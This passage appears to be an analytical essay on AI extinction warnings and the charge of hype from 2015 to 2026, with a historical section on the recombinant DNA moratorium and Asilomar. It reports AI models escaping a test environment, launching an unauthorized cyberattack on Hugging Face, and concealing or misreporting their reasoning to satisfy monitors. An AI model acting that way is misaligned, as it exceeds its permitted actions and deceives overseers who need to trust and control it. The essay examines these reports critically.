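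Alexander wrote that skeptics and believers agreed that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but differed in which point they stressed. LeCun, the most vocal skeptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought, precautions and guidelines. Horvitz had told an interviewer that the stakes justified "time and effort" even if the chance was small.

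The evidence from 2015 largely supports Alexander. Dietterich and Horvitz called the risks of superintelligence very small but asked for deeper study of it in the same article. Their position is consistent under the threshold rule, because even a very small risk of losing everything (L) justifies spending a few salaries (C) on research.

But the agreement was more limited than it seemed. The phrase "a few bright people" leaves open how many, how soon, and what they should do if progress speeds up. Alexander himself thought people still seriously disagreed about urgency, mostly because they disagreed about whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to deal with problems as they arose. Ng is also a poor example of the agreement, since he tolerated committees but thought the work unproductive.

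The two camps recommended similar actions but also told the public different things. Many skeptics wanted research on loss of control, but a person who heard "worrying about this is like worrying about Mars" would not have guessed that. Governments and funders base their spending partly on what they hear, so a reassuring tone can undercut the recommendation that comes with it.

### What events have overtaken

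Several of the factual claims behind the reassurance are out of date. Ng's example of machine translation no longer holds, because language models now translate fluently between English and Chinese. Etzioni told Inverse in 2016 that 8,000 teams had competed for $50,000 to write a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam, and that none had scored above 60%. In 2019, a program from his institute scored above 90%.

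Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction" and that people are wrong to assume a machine good at one task will be good at another. The AI100 panel had said that each application required years of focused research and had to be carefully built for its purpose. This was a fair description of the systems of 2016. A single language model can now tutor a student, write software and summarize a medical record without being rebuilt for each job.

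Other claims have held up better. No fellow in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years. When that decade ended in March 2026, AI had overtaken experts at many tasks, but no system outdid the best people in practically every field, including social skills. Ng's view that human-level AI needs new ideas still had wide support in March 2025. According to Brookings, 76% of 475 researchers in an AAAI survey that month doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. In October 2016, the White House forecast, quoted in Quality Digest, was that machines would probably not match people's broad intelligence within twenty years, a period that ends in 2036.

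The claims about catastrophe, by contrast, have not yet been tested. A run of false alarms is at least weak evidence in a debunker's favor. But the absence of a superintelligence catastrophe since 2009 favors neither side, because both sides expected none before a superintelligence existed.

Progress in AI can change the estimated chance that superintelligence will arrive soon. Suppose a skeptic in 2016 gave it a 10% chance of arriving within 25 years and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The risk over that period was 0.5%, so a precaution justified only by a risk above 1% would have looked wasteful. If the same skeptic now puts the chance of arrival at 50% and changes nothing else, the risk is 2.5%, above that threshold. A skeptic can reply that experience with real systems has lowered the 5%. That may be true, but Ng, Etzioni and the AI100 panel had mostly made a different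 argument, the one behind the Mars comparison, that superintelligence was far off.

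## Extinction warnings and the charge of hype, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, executives and other academics signed a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stuart Russell also signed. He had argued against his own field's reassurances in 2016, and by 2023 many of its leaders shared his concern.

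The organizers explained in a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted, that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement short to make this easier. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50% could both sign it, so readers learned that the signatories took the danger seriously, but not how large they thought it was or when it might come. The 2009 panel had left a similar gap when it called radical outcomes unlikely. The Center then went beyond the statement in its own headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had ranked AI beside nuclear war as a priority, but had not said that the two risks were the same size.

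### The charge of hype

Critics answered the extinction warning within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe people out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, had signed a March letter calling for a pause in development but did not sign the extinction warning. "Why are you working on this at all?" he asked in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

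The question is fair, but it does not show that the executives were insincere. Someone who fears the systems of ten years from now has no reason to switch off today's. Executives also say that a less careful rival would build the dangerous system anyway. That answer is convenient for them, but someone who believed in the danger could give it honestly.

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made a fuller case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms people were already suffering, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They argued that talk of extinction steers regulators away from these harms and towards imaginary scenarios, and that companies support it with "junk science" that outsiders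 cannot reproduce. They called the scenarios imaginary partly because they believed language models neither understand text nor reason, and they compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toy.

Their list of harms and their complaint about secrecy have held up, but their technical reason has not. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Such a system may still be harmless, but nobody can now argue that it is harmless because it cannot reason.

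The journal *Nature* made a similar argument to Hanna and Bender's in an editorial of June 2023. In an extract reposted by the AI Now Institute, the editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation. A group of AI researchers writing in The Conversation agreed that the emphasis was wrong and called superintelligent AI an even more speculative idea than general AI. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly objected to the editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), complaining that such critics wanted to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future.

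Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction assume that people who hear them will care less about wrongful arrests. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied that people can discuss both. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had called for action on both when he released the statement. Hoes and Gilardi later tested the critics' assumption on survey respondents and did not find the effect. Politicians may respond differently because legislatures have limited time.

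Critics disagree about how the warnings are supposed to help the companies. *Nature*'s editors thought the warnings weaken the case for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* describes critics who think they invite regulation that only the dominant companies could afford to comply with. A company might want both loose rules on discrimination and strict licences that keep out newcomers. But if critics treat both weak and strict regulation as proof of the strategy, no outcome could count against their claim.

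*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the first account. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril infers a motive from this suggestive sequence but has no document that records one. He also observes that the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risk, always played it down. That may count against his theory, because if frightening the public were good for business, it is odd that no earlier industry discovered this.

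### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more careful argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions adopt it. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Inventing a method, building products with it and reorganizing work around those products are separate steps, and the last can take decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, as in medicine. Society therefore gets time to notice failures and correct them. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and expect people to keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They regard a takeover by a superintelligence with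 the wrong goals as speculative, and would rather governments build resilience to many kinds of harm than restrict the technology to prevent that one.

This resembles Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Unlike Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think that the danger would grow slowly enough for people to see it coming.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people had taken up language models unusually quickly, even in cautious professions. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes how models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally in the summer of 2026 took unauthorized actions, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. No customer had adopted these models yet, and slow adoption does not protect people from accidents that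 happen before a product is released. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure, which stricter testing rules would prevent. That answer is reasonable for the Hugging Face attack, but less convincing for a system capable of doing irreversible damage in its first accident. The two sides disagree about whether such systems are coming.

### Top worries and probabilities

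The critics often add that most AI researchers do not share the fear. The best evidence for this comes from University College London (UCL). Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed authors of recent AI papers. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, who did most of the sorting, gives the full list, which includes these:

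| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

More researchers named hype than existential risk, and even more named the public's poor understanding of AI. One respondent complained that people either "overhype" AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". The debunking norm evidently persisted after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reported a 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts, found that 55% of the 671 researchers who answered a question about public concern over future AI risks attributed it largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The UCL team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025),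 likewise concluded that AI researchers tend to see the public as lacking knowledge.

The 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. Karanam acknowledges that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding the answers labelled "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" to those labelled "existential risk" gives at most 10.4%, about the same share as malicious use. This is an upper limit because one answer could have several labels, and someone worried about control may not have had extinction in mind.

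Surveys that ask for a probability give a very different impression. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 people. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to the later journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

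The two results are compatible. Suppose a hundred researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious harm from misinformation at 80%. If each names the harm that seems most likely, nobody names extinction, so a survey of top worries records 0% and a survey of probabilities records a median of 5%. A homeowner whose biggest worry is the mortgage still buys fire insurance. O'Donovan and colleagues present their figure as a "corrective" to the focus on extinction, and it does correct the impression that AI researchers think about little else. But whether to take a precaution depends on how likely the disaster is and how much harm it would do, which a ranking of worries does not measure.

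The gap is still a reason to be a little suspicious of the 5%. A researcher who multiplied probability by severity would find that a 5% chance of extinction outweighs almost everything else in the table. Either people do not worry in that way, which is likely, or some of them answer 5% when a survey requires a number, without firmly believing it. There is evidence for the second explanation too. Nolan notes that in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical estimate rose from 5% to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall.

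O'Donovan and colleagues go further and argue that asking researchers for such probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They add that AI Impacts, the organization behind the survey, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* that people have underrated the results because they misunderstand its method. Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organizers put a similar question to their audience, and the average estimate was 50.5%.

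Both large surveys are also old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the UCL team ran its survey before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and summed it up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 272 experts who put each of 24 AI risks above 5% in 2026 were judging catastrophes in general, with extinction as the extreme case.

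### Doubts about scaling

Skeptics also often cite the survey for AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research. In it, 76% of 475 researchers doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. O'Donovan and colleagues cite this result and add that 77% would put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

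By December 2026 the forecast had not failed. Mills reports that even the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of surpassing people in virtually every field. But these models have helped to solve hundreds of open mathematical problems, which few of the 475 can have expected within two years. Part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. People who count this as one of the "current approaches" of 2025 will think the majority is on its way to being wrong, while those who consider its use on this scale a new idea can say the majority was right, since new ideas were needed and researchers found them.

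The 76% figure concerns the route to AGI and is weak evidence about the date. A respondent could have thought scaling would fail and still expected someone to find a better method by 2030. Doubt about scaling is more reassuring if new methods are hard to find, and less so if AI systems can help search for them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI systems were likely to drive more and more of their own development and that extreme caution was now needed.

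Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. According to Fortune (2026), he said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He claimed that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

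Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at above 10% over the next ten years and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

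Coxon was accusing his superiors of something close to erring on the side of least drama. If he is right, the public has been hearing a milder version of what insiders think, the opposite of what the critics of 2023 alleged. The evidence is mixed. An Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC in response to the affair that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". Such vague wording does sound like couching. But the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and he had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Some executives had been blunt in public for years, and outsiders cannot check what was said in Coxon's private conversations.

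Coxon and Hubinger also made different claims, which many listeners treated as the same. Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for a longer period, to about 2036. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk before the end of 2030 is a little over 4%. Hubinger probably does not think the risk is spread evenly, but a person could accept his estimate and still be confident that nobody will die this way by 2030.

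Hubinger's figure is what people in the field call a *p(doom)*, a person's estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observed that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. The second reading seems more natural, so 10% was a poor way for Hubinger to express uncertainty, if that was all he meant.

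Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the occasion to promote a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced models. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the alarm as a "doom loop", but he was not a neutral judge, because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time.

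The size of the audience is no evidence that the warning was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had said much the same with far less effect. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Lichtenberg suggests that by September many Americans had already turned against AI because of data centres and electricity bills. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of "availability cascades", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

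### Three rebuttals

On 10 September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) told Cooper, the CNN presenter who had just interviewed Coxon, that he could stop worrying about that scenario. Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted him as a good witness to what people at the two companies think. But he doubted that those people know much about the world beyond their technical work, especially about how wars are fought. His main objection was that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how they could kill every human, and he had never seen a sophisticated attempt to explain it.

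This is a good argument against the claim that everyone would die. People live in scattered places and would fight back, so killing everyone is much harder than killing very many. But Marcus's argument is weaker against the outcome that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, described that week, in which people permanently lose control and most of them could die. It also doesn't apply to the "disempowerment" in AI Impacts' question, which requires no killing. Believers often reply that nobody can predict the exact moves by which a much stronger chess player will win. That is true, but anyone predicting doom could use the same reply to avoid giving details, so Marcus is entitled to lower his estimate when the details are missing, though he doesn't say by how much. In the same post he complains that no safety research has yet solved the core problem. Hubinger agrees with him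 on this, and it is a reason for concern.

A month after the headline appeared, Marcus warned on television that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation was not enough, as Moriarty (2026) describes in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. The earlier headline, read alone, might have made him seem like a defender of the industry. Like the skeptics of 2015, he combined a reassuring headline with a demand for precautions.

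In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asserted that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build a superintelligence. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he wrote, and we do not even know whether they are possible. He called the idea that models will improve themselves a trope from the 1960s. In the earlier formula, Newport puts P(S), the chance that superintelligence arrives, near zero for the foreseeable future, so the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe hardly matters.

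His premises support only a weaker conclusion. If nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, then nobody knows that it is many innovations away. Most researchers in the AAAI survey shared his doubts about scaling, but they did not claim that the goal was a fairy tale. The age of the self-improvement argument is also irrelevant, because no machine could write a useful program when I. J. Good published it, and now some can. One reader objected under the post that models had gone from scoring about 2% on a difficult reasoning test to solving it completely within the year.

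Newport is more persuasive on the Hugging Face attack. He blames OpenAI for removing restrictions from its agents and releasing them into a poorly contained environment. He expects more such "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are, and he wants governments to intervene. A reader who rejects everything Coxon said about extinction could support much the same policy for Newport's reasons.

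The science writer Philip Ball wrote in October, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had caused such a panic, and dismaying that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He argued that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else, and that the danger has become part of this myth.

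Ball is right that skill at training models does not make a person an authority on the fate of humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts knew little about even the basic concepts of AI safety. But this applies equally to experts who offer reassurance. Ball's history is also doubtful. He presents extinction as a story that the industry imposed, yet his own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and many of the field's leaders were trying to persuade the public not to believe that story between 2009 and 2016. Officials deciding on precautions also still need some estimate of the risk, wherever the idea came from.

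All three writers accept that the insiders mean what they say, and none relies on the simplest form of the hype charge, that the warnings are a deliberate sales trick. Marcus thinks some companies "really believe this kind of thing", Newport reached the same view by talking to people close to those companies, and Ball says the industry now seems to believe its own myth.

### The coming share sale

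Others did make that charge, and they had reason to be suspicious. When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing a sale of its own. Investors pay more for a powerful technology, and a warning that AI could end the world implies that it is powerful. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) joked that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails. He argued that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it.

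The details only partly fit the theory. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had given up the obvious financial reason to inflate the company's value, though he may have had other motives. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, but their remarks could have harmed the public offering. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, demanded that it be halted until someone had investigated the claims. Anthropic went public in November, but this does not settle whether the warnings raised the price, lowered it or made no difference. The theory also does not easily explain why people with nothing to sell, such as academics, signed in 2023, or why Meta's leaders, who had an AI business to promote, did not.

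Suppose, however, that the motive is real. Its effect on the evidence can be worked out. Write D for the hypothesis that the danger is serious and E for the fact that insiders warn of it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of D should be multiplied by

P(E|D) / P(E|not D).

In a hypothetical case, insiders have a 60% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is serious and a 10% chance if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, so a warning should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of serious danger from 5% to about 24%. If a share sale makes insiders likely to issue warnings even without serious danger, the 10% might rise to 50%. The ratio then falls to 1.2, and the reader's estimate should rise only to about 6%. If insiders would issue the same warning in either case, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 5%.

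Even if a commercial motive makes the warning worthless as evidence of danger, the warning does not become evidence of safety. It would be evidence of safety only if insiders were more likely to warn when the danger was absent than when it was present, and a share sale gives no reason to think so. A reader who discounts everything that Anthropic's employees say is left with the estimate that other evidence supports, which need not be close to zero.

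### Warnings about unreleased models

Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes concealed their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some of her sources thought researchers could fix these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

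OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The report supports Coxon's claim that people inside the companies are more worried than official statements suggest. It does not support his date or Hubinger's percentage, because an employee can think a model is unsafe to release without expecting it to kill anyone. Two dozen anonymous sources are a lot for a news story but a small share of the staff at two large companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. It is less likely than it was in September that the warnings are meant to raise the price of the offering, although employees who own shares still gain if the price goes up.

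Physicists could test the cold fusion claim by repeating the experiment. Researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot run the models that alarmed Mills's sources, so they have no comparable way to confirm or debunk the warning.

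## Recombinant DNA: biologists who warned and then reassured

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments, although nobody had been hurt and they could not say how likely harm was. Less than four years later their chairman, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, drafted a statement calling the alarm exaggerated. AI researchers met in 2009 where the biologists had met, and mostly offered reassurance. The biologists had a harder task because they were withdrawing a warning that the public had already adopted.

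### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often from different species. Talbot explains the usual method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their chromosome. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid and to cut up DNA from a fly, a frog or a person, then mixes the two in a test tube. Some plasmids close again with a piece of the foreign DNA joined into the loop. The researcher puts these back into bacteria, which copy them each time they divide. The foreign piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA.

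The fear began when Berg planned to test whether SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, could carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz was also interested in copying SV40's DNA inside the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In June 1971 Mertz described the work during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that altered bacteria might escape, settle in people and give them cancer. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

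There was already some evidence against the fear. Early batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40, and the information doctors had by 1973 on several million recipients did not suggest any change in their cancer rates. But nobody had followed these people thoroughly, and catching a virus from a vaccine is different from carrying its genes in one's gut bacteria.

Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), the two scientists never sent it because they feared retaliation from James Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor and had co-discovered DNA's structure. Berg was indignant at the criticism but shelved the *E. coli* part of the experiment that autumn.

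In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique simple enough for almost any laboratory to use. Strangers began calling Berg to ask for materials. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), they would describe "some kind of horror experiment", and Berg would find that they had not considered the danger at all.

### A pause without a probability

Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Paul Marks, a senior Academy official, said he was as concerned about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards.

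In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in three leading journals, asking scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The group also called for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, and for an international conference early the next year.

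The biologists who called for the moratorium offered no estimate of the risk because they had no basis for one. Instead, they kept the precaution limited enough that even a small chance of disaster would justify it. The moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment and would probably end at the conference, only seven months later. Many biologists disliked the request, but as far as anyone knows they all complied.

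About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Few of them knew much about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, demanded to know which members of one panel had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, had circulated a 16-page memorandum asking for stricter limits than Berg's committee had proposed.

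Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organizers, jumped up to ask what had changed in six months. The conference had few new data on the hazard, but scientists could now see what they would lose if the pause continued.

Sydney Brenner, who worked for Britain's Medical Research Council in Cambridge, suggested that researchers use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers described what might happen in court if somebody fell ill, which made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning they approved a provisional statement that let most research resume under safeguards. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg.

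According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the central principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes their two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks and exit showers. Biological containment started at EK1, which used ordinary *E. coli* K-12. EK2 required a weakened form of K-12, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required researchers to confirm that form's safety by feeding it to animals.

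These scales ranked the hazards without measuring them. NIH officials conceded in the guidelines that, for the time being, the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on", and a critic of the research quoted the phrase with approval in a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson (1976). The critic was right about how little was known, but a rough ranking is still useful. A sealed laboratory reduces the chance of an escape whether the risk began at one in a hundred or one in a million, and a committee can relax a rule when it learns the risk is smaller than it thought.

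### The public takes up the warning

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had suggested in the press that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The council halted the riskier work and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they reached much the same compromise as the experts. They recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

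Berg travelled from one city council to the next to head off what he called "pre-emptive strikes", while members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, made up mostly of nonscientists, to license laboratories. Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". When a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he declined to say.

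Many people feared what biologists would do with the technique if it worked, and no finding about the weakness of a laboratory strain could reassure them. The organizers of Asilomar had deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, defend this on the grounds that time was short and such uses were remote. But Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the same television audience that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at Caltech, told Time's *Doomsday* that biologists had become custodians of "great and terrible power".

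Watson rejected the moratorium altogether. He called it "a silly emotional response", compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s, and described himself as a "jackass" for having signed. He had once been more cautious. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, held in January 1973 to discuss tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale argued that researchers trying to control cancer should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died. Watson replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have had no part in the work.

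### What the experiments showed

In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported this to the NIH in July, and within days *The New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All".

Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which a cell must edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of human DNA would seldom make the human protein. The discovery removed one of the routes to harm that people had imagined at Asilomar.

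An NIH team that included the virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test of Pollack's fear. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. In a P4 laboratory they put its complete DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and checked the mice for polyoma infection. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria had not infected the mice with the virus. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the team purified and injected them, though much less efficiently than the virus did.

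The mouse experiment was a sensitive test of whether gut bacteria can deliver a tumour virus to an animal, because a virus that got through even once could multiply until the team detected it. But the test was narrow, since it measured infection rather than cancer and used only one virus and bacteria bred to be weak. It could not show what would happen if the same DNA reached a strain that thrives in the gut, and it had no bearing on toxins or antibiotic resistance.

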